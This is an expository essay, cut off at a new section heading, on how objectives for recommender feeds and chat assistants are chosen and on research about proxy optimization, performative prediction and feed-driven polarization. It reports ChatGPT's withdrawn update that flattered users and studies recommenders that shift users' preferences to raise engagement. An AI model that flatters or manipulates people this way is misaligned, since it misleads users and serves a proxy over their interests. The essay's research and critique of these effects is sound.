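# How the objectives of small AI components are chosen, and what those components do to people once deployed

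## What a component objective is and where it sits in a larger system

A component objective is the quantity that developers build or train one part of an AI system to raise or lower. In an email service, the spam filter's objective is a low rate of misfiled messages. In a music app, the ranking formula's objective may be the chance that a listener plays the next song to the end. A product that looks like one piece of software, such as a social media feed or a chat assistant, contains many such parts, each with its own objective. Critics charge that companies choose these objectives with little thought for society, and that the parts then change how people read, work, buy and receive care. Testing either charge requires knowing which part has which objective, and who chose it.

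### Basic terms

A navigation app illustrates most of these terms. One *component*, or part, predicts how long each route will take, and another ranks the routes. The predictor's *target variable*, meaning the recorded outcome that a predictive model learns to predict, is the duration of past trips, and its objective is to keep the gap between predicted and actual durations small. The ranking component has a different objective, which is to put the quickest route first. Travel time is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of what they actually want, which might be a safe or calm journey. If tolls matter too, the developers must set a *weight*, the number that fixes how much one predicted outcome or signal counts in a combined score. At two minutes per pound, a £3 toll counts the same as six extra minutes of travel.

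Before releasing a new formula, the company may run an *A/B test*, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on its users. Half the drivers get the old formula, half get the new one, and the company compares their travel times. Suppose the new formula wins because it sends cars through quiet residential streets. The noise on those streets is a *downstream effect*, a change in people or institutions that follows from a component's use and that its objective does not measure. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) uses driving directions that congest calm neighbourhoods as an example of recommendations that affect non-users. The residents may never have opened the app, and the test measures only drivers' travel times, so it cannot detect the noise however many drivers take part.

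In media products, *engagement* means recorded user activity such as clicks, likes, comments, viewing time and return visits. Watching a cooking video to the end counts as engagement, whether or not the viewer is glad of it afterwards. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why platforms use engagement as a proxy for larger goals such as advertising revenue and user contentment. Platforms can measure immediately whether a user engaged with a post, but they have no good way to tell how showing that one post affects revenue or the user's contentment months later.

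Developers of chat products also train models with a *reward signal*, a score they use to make some outputs more likely than others. A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer can become a reward signal. Often the score comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on human judgements so that it can rate far more answers than people could.

### The parts of a social media feed

The software that picks posts for a feed is a recommender system, which selects items from a large pool to show to a given user. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray piece together the usual design from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The details differ between companies, but the sequence of stages is much the same.

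Filters come first. Engineers train classifiers to recognise categories of unwanted material, such as nudity or spam, and each classifier's objective is accuracy on its own category. Policy staff usually define the categories, partly in response to laws that in some countries make a company liable for defamation or hate speech it carries. The filters remove some posts from the pool and mark others for a lower rank later.

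Candidate selection then cuts a pool of perhaps millions of items to around 500. Where people follow accounts, the candidates are mostly new posts from those accounts. Elsewhere, engineers use a smaller version of the ranking model that needs less computation, sometimes one trained to imitate the full model. Computing time is limited because, as Narayanan notes, platforms won't accept a slower app. Engineers typically settle this stage among themselves, although a post that the smaller model leaves out can't appear, even if the later stages would have ranked it highly.

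For each surviving post, a set of predictors estimates the probability that the user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. Machine-learning engineers are responsible for these predictors. The target variables are past likes, comments and shares, and the objective is predictive accuracy. Even perfect accuracy in predicting comments would not settle whether more comments are desirable. Narayanan explains that the predictions are based on how people with similar habits responded to similar posts. They are often wrong for individuals. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, though he argues that the algorithms are accurate in the aggregate and that this is what makes them powerful.

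That decision is made at the next stage, in the combined score, which some platforms call a value model. In most feeds this score is mainly a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities. Thorburn and colleagues describe several ways to set the weights. Product managers and engineers can set them by hand. They can make a weight negative, as for a click on "See Fewer Posts Like This", or vary the weights from user to user. They can also have software search for the weights that best raise a single overriding metric, such as the share of users who keep coming back, in which case people choose the metric instead of the weights. The weights may have to be revised when the design changes. If the like button gets bigger, for example, people press it more readily and a like means less. The score normally also contains terms other than engagement, such as a penalty for probable low-quality news, which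 is why Thorburn and colleagues write that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement."

The final ordering step adjusts the list as a whole, because a strict ranking could fill the screen with posts by one author or about one dispute. Instagram has penalized successive posts from the same account, and YouTube has experimented with capping how many similar videos appear close together. Designers set these rules to add variety or to be fair to lesser-known creators. Advertisements usually come from a separate recommender. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that this recommender often has a different objective from the one that picks the posts.

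Newer technology has not changed this structure. X, formerly Twitter, published the code for its For You feed on 20 January 2026. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that the feed now uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chat models, adapted from the language model Grok-1. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the guide that accompanies the code, the system gathers posts from followed accounts and the wider platform, the transformer predicts engagement probabilities for each post, and the system combines these into a weighted score. Although the predictor is far more capable, someone must still decide how much a comment counts toward that score. xAI's update of May 2026 added components for content understanding, advertisements and candidate sourcing.

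### One score, two posts

How much hangs on the weights is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a feed uses only two predictions:

score = (weight on likes × probability of a like) + (weight on comments × probability of a comment)

| | Probability of a like | Probability of a comment | Score, both weights 1 | Score, comments weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
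| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

With both weights at 1, post A wins by 0.11 to 0.07. Raising the weight on comments to 5 makes post B win, 0.19 to 0.15. The two posts tie when that weight is 3, and B leads at any higher weight. Someone changed only the weight on comments between the two columns of scores, and the posts, readers and predictors stayed the same.

Post A might be a holiday photograph, and post B might be a provocation about immigration or a neighbour's request for a good plumber. The formula gives a comment the same credit whichever post B is, so the higher weight's effect on a community depends on which sort of post tends to attract comments there. A company can correct for this by also subtracting half the predicted probability that a post is low-quality. If a classifier puts that probability at 0.10 for B and zero for A, B's score drops to 0.14 and A leads again. This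 correction works only as well as the classifier, which has its own objective and human labels.

A company that wants to know whether a weight of 5 is better than a weight of 1 will usually run an A/B test. In the basic form Narayanan describes, the company gives the change to a random subset of users and compares how many of them open the app on a given day with a control group. This can catch a feed that people enjoy for an hour and then resent. Slow effects are harder to catch, because a platform makes countless changes in six months and can test only a few of them for that long. Facebook ran a long test on notifications and found that sending more of them raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. Even long tests miss collective effects, because they assume that each user's behaviour is independent of every other user's. If a new weight coarsens public debate, people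 in the control group are exposed to the coarser debate too.

### The parts of a chat assistant

A chat assistant starts from a base model, a large neural network trained to predict text. In episode *#92* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Brian Christian, who wrote the book *The Alignment Problem*, described the objective as essentially filling in the blank in existing text. Researchers at the company that trains the model set this objective, and it has no term for helpfulness or honesty.

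Those qualities have to come from later training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The company published it after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI first fine-tunes the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, so the objective at this step is to resemble good examples. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and training uses reward signals to rate them and makes the higher-rated ones more likely. OpenAI says that when it defines these signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them.

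According to OpenAI, the set of training signals and their relative weights shape an assistant's behaviour. These weights do the same job as those in a feed, but they are applied at a different stage. A feed applies its formula every time someone opens the app, so an engineer who changes a weight can watch the order change. An assistant's weights are applied during training. Their influence is then spread across the model's parameters, and nobody can read a weight off the finished model or change one without retraining. Users supply the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and hired writers supply many of the example answers, but the company's staff decide how much each source counts.

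Companies use product tests to decide whether to release a trained model. As of May 2025, OpenAI tested new versions on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and said it treated the results as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to each model, which they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Finally, the company ran an A/B test on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. A reply that pleased a user but led to a bad decision a month later would do well in the A/B test.

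### Whose goals the objective serves

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) divide the problem according to which people are meant. A system has *direct alignment* when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, their term for whoever creates, runs and controls it, regardless of what it does to others. *Social alignment* also requires the system's effects on the welfare of everyone else to be acceptable. The difference is externalities, the economists' term for effects on people who have neither agreed to them nor been compensated.

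Direct alignment requires the operator to work out what it wants, convey this to the system, and get the system to act on it correctly. It can fail at any of these steps. Korinek and Balwit imagine a developer who wants to avoid racial bias in a tool that screens job applicants, so he removes race from its data. The tool still picks up race from names, addresses and schools, so the developer fails to achieve his own goal.

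In their most instructive pair of examples, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation model for a feed to maximise engagement and finds that it has sharply increased political polarization. In the first example he carries on, which is a failure of social alignment. In the second he is dismayed. Here the failure is one of direct alignment, because the goal he gave the system was too narrow to capture what he cared about. Only Mark's reaction differs between the two examples, so an outsider could not tell them apart by measuring polarization and would need to find out what Mark knew and when. The distinction matters for the remedy, because the dismayed Mark needs only a better objective, while the other will change course only under law, market pressure or social norms. Both examples assume that the model increases polarization, so they are not evidence that real feeds do.

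Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that "acceptable" is a loose standard. They cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method short of dictatorship combines everyone's preferences into a complete and consistent ranking for society. They therefore use a weaker test, under which a system violates social alignment when its choices contradict rankings on which society generally agrees. They also allow some externalities, as long as the balance of benefit and harm is one that society would choose. This standard works well enough for discrimination in hiring, but it helps much less with the weight on comments, because people have no settled view of how much political argument a feed should contain.

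### Recommenders as a present case of the alignment problem

Much early writing on alignment dealt with powerful systems that did not yet exist. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that by 2016 he saw researchers in long-term AI safety and in the ethics of existing data systems moving towards a shared agenda, although about half the people he suggested this to disagreed. Recommender systems were an obvious subject for both groups, because they pursued explicit objectives and already had billions of users.

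In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommender systems were a good problem for effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. They argued that the big feeds are optimized for metrics such as clicks and time spent because these are easy to measure and improve, though they correlate only weakly with what users care about. Their main reason for working on the problem was that methods tested on deployed systems, with plentiful human feedback, might carry over to more capable AI. They also estimated the direct harm. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on the large platforms, or 100 million person-years every year. If better recommenders would improve that time by 1%, people lose the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually by using the existing ones. The 1% is a guess, and Vendrov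 said he had very low confidence in the whole calculation.

The essay also blamed recommenders for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. A commenter named Rohin checked the four links cited for these claims. Two led to news articles, one to a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one to research on phones, which might apply as much to email as to feeds. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", but said that their main argument did not depend on it. That is fair for the argument from practice, but it leaves little evidence for the estimate of direct harm.

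In the same discussion, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender raised another difficulty, which is how to measure whether a recommender is aligned with its users. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If a service follows their stated wishes and more of them cancel, it is unclear which preference was the real one. The engineer added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing hours, so its interests should match its customers' as long as people pay for what they want.

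Vendrov later joined the group around Jonathan Stray whose 2021 paper named the "recommender alignment problem", which is how to fit recommendations to the goals of users, system designers and society. Alignment writers still draw on this work. For example, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI systems and institutions together, cites it.

### Two claims and the evidence that would bear on them

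Critics make two claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. The *scrutiny claim* is that companies choose component objectives with little examination of what those objectives will do to society. The *effects claim* is that the components, once deployed, cause large changes in people and institutions that their objectives do not measure.

Interviews and internal records are the most direct evidence for or against the scrutiny claim. The claim is stronger if developers report that they picked a target variable because the data was already available, or if launch documents discuss only engagement. Evidence that staff weighed social effects before launch, turned down a profitable option because of them, or paid for long tests whose results could embarrass them would count against it. A bad outcome proves little by itself, since careful people also misjudge complicated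 systems.

Published accounts of recommender systems give mixed evidence on how carefully companies examine their objectives. Stray and colleagues called current practice "fundamentally reactive" in 2021: companies deal with problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and tend to notice those that affect the designers and their social circles. The same paper describes companies that changed their recommenders to improve factual accuracy, diversity or well-being. Narayanan writes that developers know engagement is only a proxy, and that the code that calculates it may be a small fraction of the whole. He also infers, from leaked documents and from views common among technologists, that Facebook's engineers preferred on principle not to decide which kinds of content should thrive and relied on the data instead. They had reasons for this position, but it results in nobody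 examining the effects. A workable test of scrutiny is therefore whether someone with the power to change the objective asked before launch how it would affect things it doesn't measure.

The best evidence for the effects claim is an experiment that changes only the component's objective and measures something the objective omits, such as users' mood or their feelings about political opponents. Audits also help when they can trace unequal treatment to a particular target variable. Large, long trials that find no change would count against the claim, as would finding the same harm without the component, for instance in a feed that shows the newest posts first. In 2022 Stray and colleagues described the evidence on adolescent well-being and polarization as mixed, and warned that the effects of a recommender are hard to separate from the effects of what users create and share.

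Null results need careful reading because a trial that compares individuals can rule out a large effect on individuals and still miss one that reaches both groups. A/B tests have the same limit. Whether an effect counts as large also depends on how it is measured. A shift in mood too small for any one person to notice may matter across a billion users, and a severe effect on a few thousand patients may not show up in an average.

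Either claim could be true without the other. A company might pick a weight in an afternoon and do no harm, or deliberate for a year over an objective that still harms the people it affects. In the second case, urging the company to think harder would not help those people.

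## Theory: how an objective that works locally can harm the whole

An objective can suit one part of a system but harm the whole. Charles Hitch described this problem in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953). Hitch was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He wrote for practitioners of operations research, who use scientific methods to compare practical alternatives such as convoy formations or delivery routes. Any such comparison needs a criterion, a test for ranking the alternatives. Hitch complained that researchers usually took the first plausible criterion that came to mind, or tried several and compromised among the results. He warned that calculating with the wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question.

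### Sub-optimization

*Sub-optimization* means choosing among a narrow range of options at a level below the top of an organisation. *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953), a lecture that elaborates Hitch's paper, gives examples. A sales department that maximises sales per dollar of selling expense can lower the firm's profits, because it can easily raise the ratio by ignoring customers who take effort to win. A foreman who minimises rejected parts can also lower profits if he slows the production line so much that the firm loses more in missed orders than it saves in scrap.

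No large organisation can do without sub-optimization, since its top managers can't compare every possible use of every resource. Hitch did not object to it. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (Hitch, 1956), a comment on another researcher's speech, he explained that the point of his earlier paper was that researchers can reduce a problem to a workable size and still reach valid conclusions, provided the lower-level criterion is consistent with the objectives above it.

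His example was the screen of warships that protects a convoy from submarines. A natural criterion is the chance of stopping enemy submarines from getting through. By that test, the best policy is probably to keep every ship in harbour. If the navy rules that out, the best policy becomes an extremely dense screen. Dense screens use more ships, so the navy can form fewer of them and may not be able to move enough cargo across the Atlantic, which is the purpose of the screens. Hitch warned against any criterion that needs one constraint after another to stop it from giving absurd results.

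Dividing a feed into filters, predictors and a ranking formula is the same kind of sub-optimization. If a spam classifier's only objective were to let no spam through, it could succeed by blocking every post, much as the navy could by staying in port. The engineers who build it need an objective that also accounts for the posts people want to read, but they don't need a theory of the good society to choose one.

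Consistency also fails when one department's choices change costs elsewhere. McKean imagined a delivery department seeking the cheapest way to get machine parts to customers within 48 hours. If it counts only its own costs, it may overlook that running its own trucks would give the firm more freedom in siting new plants, or would make other departments' shipments more expensive. He compared this with a factory that pays for the soft coal it burns while its neighbours pay the extra laundry bills and perhaps doctors' bills. Korinek and Balwit based their idea of social alignment on such externalities. McKean discussed charging departments for what they use as one remedy. He thought that soldiers who bought their clothing from an allowance would take better care of it, but that if they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from it, they might make choices that suited the army poorly.

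Hitch also suspected that operations researchers chose criteria carelessly because they regarded value judgements as unscientific and therefore not quite respectable, and so rushed on to the mathematics. In his experience, a study's results depended far more on the criterion than on the mathematical model, though most of the debate was about the model. Some researchers let the client choose the criterion, which he considered no better because the client understood the implications even less. This is one economist's impression of his colleagues, not a survey finding, but his complaint is much the same as the scrutiny claim.

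Nobody has found a procedure that guarantees a good criterion. RAND's economists called this the criterion problem, and Barry Watts's *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (2017) traces it through military and economic history. He quotes Hitch and McKean's 1960 conclusion that "there is no all-purpose criterion", because the right test depends on the available options and on what anyone can measure. In one of his cases, the German submarine campaign against Allied shipping, the tonnage lost to submarines peaked in November 1942, and many observers concluded that Germany had come close to cutting Britain's supply line. Watts argues that neither the facts nor recent analyses support this, and that the tonnage totals offer little insight into why the Allies won. He admits that he didn't pick his cases at random, but a few cases that clearly call for different criteria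 are enough to rule out a universal one.

A criterion that has worked well can stop working. McKean told a story about a motorcycle policeman who judged his speed by the gap between himself and the car he was chasing. When the car shot ahead, he concluded that his motorcycle had stopped, and got off. Criteria often fail because a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target, a pattern called *Goodhart's law* after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

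### Optimizing an incomplete proxy

Hitch's argument leaves open how much harm an inconsistent objective can do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) addresses this mathematically. In the model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world, such as a feed's revenue and the well-being of its users. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The designer can't list everything that matters, so they give the machine a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

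Suppose someone has ten free hours a week and spends *a* of them watching videos and *b* with friends, so that *a* + *b* = 10. The first hours of each activity matter most, so let the value of the week be √*a* + √*b*. The video app's objective includes only *a*.

| Hours of video (*a*) | Hours with friends (*b*) | Proxy | Value of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
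| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Moving from (2, 8) to (5, 5) raises the value of the week from 4.24 to 4.47, so the viewer is better off. Going on to (10, 0) lowers it to 3.16. An early test would therefore look good even with better measurement. A company that asked viewers about their whole lives as well as counting their hours would find both figures rising until *a* reached 5. After that, the hours keep rising while life gets worse, though the viewer stays better off than at the start until *a* passes 8. The company could run a careful test in the first month, correctly find that viewers benefit, and do all the damage later with the same objective.

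Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, as *b* does here. That level may be tolerable, but their main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. Let *U*(*s*) be the value of a state of the world *s*, and let *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 mean that resources allow that state. The condition is that, for every number *u*, the states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, pursuing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes value below any chosen level, whichever optimization method the machine uses.

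Diminishing returns usually make the condition true. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra value from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources used. They show that the condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as each attribute grows, if the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, and if every unit uses at least some minimum amount of resources. In the ten-hour example, the loss stops at 3.16 because nobody can see friends for less than zero hours. Savings have no such floor, because they can turn into debts that can keep growing.

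Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The feed starts in chronological or random order, with high diversity and well-being. The designers include only revenue and quality of engagement in the proxy. With invented starting figures of 1, 1, 7 and 7, value begins at 16 and rises to 20 if all four attributes reach 5. It ends at about 14.1, when the two attributes in the proxy are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run, value also rises, levels off and then drops quickly, and every other choice of two attributes ends in a loss too.

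Nobody estimated these quantities from a real feed, so we can't use the example to judge whether any actual feed has passed its peak. The model also includes only the designer's values, so the theorem doesn't cover harms that the designer doesn't mind. Defining *U* as the value to society as a whole would include those harms, but Arrow's proof is an obstacle to combining everyone's preferences into a single ranking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave that problem to future work.

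Their remedies come from changing the assumptions. If the machine can leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any rise in a suitably built proxy is a real gain. In the ten-hour example, the app could not take any time away from friends, so viewing could grow only if the person had idle hours to fill. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult in practice.

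A designer can also inspect the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the machine a new proxy or switch it off. But between inspections the machine might destroy a great deal of *b* for a tiny gain in *a*, and the only safe response to that possibility is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the machine wastes nothing and lowers an omitted attribute only in order to raise the proxy. A designer who puts the most sensitive attributes in the proxy can then be sure of improvement, as long as the world changes slowly compared with the time between inspections. At (2, 8), an extra hour of video is worth about twice as much as an extra hour with friends, so *a* is the right target. At (5, 5) they are worth the same, and the designer should switch the machine off.

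Companies already revise their objectives often, but this safer position also depends on the inspector in the model, who sees the whole state of the world and knows how much each attribute currently matters. A product team that reviews its weights every month by checking whether *a* went up would approve each step on the way to (10, 0).

### Predictions that change what they predict

A component that only makes predictions can also change its surroundings, because people respond to predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of this. A prediction is *performative* when deploying the model changes the data later used to judge it. For example, if a navigation app forecasts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and it fills up.

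The data people generate can depend on which model is in use. A *stable point* is a model that has the lowest error on the data resulting from its own use, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. An *optimum* is the model with the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce. A company may be able to reach a stable point just by retraining on the latest data until the model stops changing, but finding the optimum requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

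Suppose an app predicts how many minutes of video its average user will watch in a day, and fills the queue accordingly. People watch more when the queue is longer, so average viewing is 10 minutes plus half the last prediction. After each round, the company sets the new prediction to the average it just observed.

| Prediction in use | Average viewing that follows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 |
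| 15 | 17.5 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 |
| 20 | 20 |

Starting from 0, retraining gives predictions of 10, 15 and 17.5, which approach 20, where prediction and outcome agree. At that point the model is accurate, so an accuracy test would not reveal that people now watch twice as much as they did under the first prediction.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people respond weakly enough to the model, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction, γ is how sharply it curves upwards around the best model, and β is how quickly its slope can change as the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be less than 1. In the example, ε is 0.5, and the distance from 20 halves each round. If ε were 1.5, the predictions would be 10, 25, 47.5 and so on, growing without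 limit.

In this example the stable point is also the optimum, but the two would differ if longer queues also made people's viewing more varied. If the variance were twice the prediction, retraining would still lead to 20, where the average squared error is 40. A prediction of 16 would produce average viewing of 18 and a variance of 32, so the average squared error would be 32 + 2² = 36. The model with the lowest error therefore underestimates viewing by two minutes on average, but it makes people's viewing less varied and so easier to predict.

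Such a model can be accurate without being desirable. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, criticise research on performative prediction for concentrating on accuracy and mostly treating people's responses as an obstacle. They point out that maximising average accuracy is itself a theory of social good, in which everyone gains the same amount from a correct prediction and everyone's gain counts equally. Their example is a school that uses a model to choose which students get help with a final exam. Even if the school maximises the number of successes, it has not considered who gets the help or how much each student would benefit from passing. The equations in the video example leave out the same kind of information. They would fit a physiotherapy exercise app equally well, where doubling daily minutes might be welcome.

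### Recommenders that shift preferences

A recommender trained for engagement over many visits has a more direct way to make its users predictable. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Such a system can score well by learning what people like, but also by shifting them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. No engineer has to intend the shift, because the training favours any recommendation that leads to more engagement later.

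Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences changed with what they saw. They trained a model on records of past interactions to estimate, before a new recommender was deployed, how it would change users' preferences. They then penalised recommenders for moving preferences outside a range of "safe shifts", such as the changes that would have occurred without the system's interference. In the simulation, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement.

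The researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users changed, so the result can't be used to estimate how much a real feed changes people's tastes. It does give a concrete example of the incentive, and it suggests that a company could check for such shifts in advance. The penalty still depends on a judgement about which changes are acceptable. Someone who comes to love opera through a music app has also changed, and a rule that favours the tastes people would have had without the app could discourage that.

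### A popularity ranking with human readers

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) combines a model of this kind of feedback with experiments on people. The model ranks ten news articles about the same event, each with a political stance from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right). Readers arrive one at a time, click on an article, and may then "highlight" it by liking or sharing it. The chance of a click depends on the article's position in the list and on how its stance compares with the reader's. Clicks make an article more popular, and popular articles move up the list for later readers.

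The platform controls two settings. The engagement reward, η, is the extra popularity an article gains when a reader highlights it, so an ordinary click adds 1 point and a highlighted click adds 1 + η. Personalization, λ, sets how separate the rankings are for left, centre and right readers. A click adds full points to the ranking for the reader's own group and (1 − λ) times as many to the others, so everyone sees the same list at λ = 0, while at λ = 1 each group's list depends only on its own members' clicks.

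In May and June 2025, D'Ignazi and colleagues first measured how 432 participants in the United States behaved when the lists of articles were in random order. The topics were gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Moving an article up one place made it about 9% more likely to attract a click, so an article would be about 2.2 times as likely to attract a click in first place as in tenth. Participants also favoured articles that matched their stance. Centrists chose matching articles about twice as often as expected by chance, and people at the extremes about 1.5 times as often as expected. Extreme-left participants highlighted about 50% of the articles they clicked, extreme-right participants about 47%, and moderates and centrists between 30% and 40%.

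The engagement reward gives more extreme readers more influence because they highlight more often. At η = 100, a click adds 51 points on average if the reader highlights half the time, and 36 if the reader highlights 35% of the time. The more extreme reader therefore has about 1.4 times as much influence on the ranking. If everyone highlighted at the same rate, the reward would not give extreme readers this advantage, however large it was.

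D'Ignazi and colleagues then used these measurements in simulations of 250 artificial readers, running 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. They tracked *audience extremism*, the average distance of clicked articles from the political centre, and *audience polarization*, the gap in average stance between articles clicked by right-leaning readers and those clicked by left-leaning readers. Both rose as either setting increased, and personalization had the stronger effect. Neither measure covers affective polarization, which concerns feelings about political opponents.

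The second experiment had 1,534 participants, whose behaviour changed the rankings. Twelve rankings, three for each topic, counted clicks alone and showed everyone the same list. Another twelve used full personalization and an engagement reward of 100. Each ran for about 253 interactions. Compared with the shared lists, personalization and the reward together raised clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side by about 20%, among both left-leaning and right-leaning participants. Clicks on centrist articles fell by about 15 to 20%. Extreme-right articles had an average position of 7.7 out of 10 in the shared lists and 3.2 in the lists for right-leaning participants, while centrist articles moved from 2.4 to 5.5. Audience extremism rose on every topic, though not significantly on climate change, and audience polarization rose on every topic except gender policies.

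This is good evidence that the feedback loop can operate with human readers, but weaker evidence about engagement rewards, because the experiment changed both settings at once. Only the simulations separate their effects. Their predictions correlated at 0.88 with the experimental results across the eight pairings of topic and ranking method, which is some reason to trust them. The experiment also had only three runs per topic and method, too few for a test that treats each run as a single observation. Clicks within a run aren't independent, because each click changes the list for the next reader. The researchers repeated their tests on blocks of 10 to 50 clicks and found the same pattern, which partly addresses this problem.

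The setting was artificial as well. Paid participants had to choose one of ten articles about a contentious event and couldn't switch to another topic or leave. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that the loop could be stronger on a real platform, where users can comment repeatedly instead of highlighting an article once. It could also be weaker there, since most of what people see isn't political. The experiment recorded what people clicked but not whether their opinions changed. This matters because field experiments around the 2020 US election changed what people saw on real feeds but had limited short-run effects on their attitudes.

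### What could prevent the harm

Weak optimization can prevent this harm. In the ten-hour example, an app that gets no further than (5, 5) does only good. The theorem assumes a machine that pushes the proxy as high as it can go, and real components often fall well short of that. Ranking models predict individuals poorly, and staff change the formula before it has been fully optimized. But this protection disappears as the technology improves. An objective that was harmless with a crude predictor may become harmful with a better one, such as X's transformer, even if nobody changes the formula's weights.

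Limits on particular harms can help too. If the viewer always keeps at least four hours for friends, the push towards more video stops at (6, 4), where the week is worth 4.45, still above the 4.24 at the start. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, prefer such boundaries to a single score that tries to include everything. They accept that one simple score may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, but argue that where people disagree and knowledge is incomplete, setting boundaries can be more robust than optimizing, provided someone reacts quickly when things go wrong. Hitch's harbour example is a reason for caution, because ruling out one absurd answer led to another. A limit also protects only what someone has thought of and can measure, and the attributes most at risk in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are the ones nobody wrote down.

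Competition could limit the harm without anyone imposing a rule. If viewers notice that they rarely see their friends, blame the app and move to a rival that leaves them more time, the company has a reason to stop well before (10, 0). The Netflix engineer's argument that subscriptions align a service with its customers relies on this pressure. It fails if viewers don't trace the loss to the app, or if every rival pursues the same proxy. It also doesn't help people who were never customers, such as the residents of a quiet street full of diverted cars. McKean thought that market prices gave a firm's departments useful guidance about the cost of resources, but the factory didn't have to pay for its neighbours' laundry.

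Competition may make matters worse. If advertisers pay for viewing time, a company that stops at five hours loses revenue to one that goes on to eight. Rival components can also influence one another directly, as pricing programs do when each responds to the other's prices. Rosenfeld and Xu list competition between service providers among the things conventional learning methods ignore. The models of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Perdomo, Carroll and D'Ignazi contain no second company either, so conclusions about competition drawn from them rest on argument rather than a theorem or simulation.

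Users can also react against a system, and retraining may then settle or may not. Suppose viewers in the video example dislike a long queue and watch less because of it, so that average viewing is 10 − 0.5 × the last prediction. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and settles near 6.67. The predictions have still changed how much people watch, but this time they have reduced it. If viewers react twice as strongly, the predictions alternate between 10 and 0 and never settle.

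The popularity ranking depends more on what users do, since it amplifies only what they click and highlight. In the second experiment, centrist participants clicked on much the same mix of articles under both ranking methods. D'Ignazi and colleagues expect weaker amplification where engagement is less concentrated among people with extreme views, and suggest testing this on Wikipedia, Reddit and Bluesky.

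## Interviews and fieldwork: how objectives get chosen

Hitch complained, from his own experience of colleagues, that researchers took the first plausible criterion that came to mind. Social scientists have since observed and interviewed people who choose objectives, mostly data scientists building predictive models. Their studies record what these people considered, what they gave up and why, so they bear directly on the scrutiny claim. But the studies cover few people, who were not chosen at random.

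### A car-loan project

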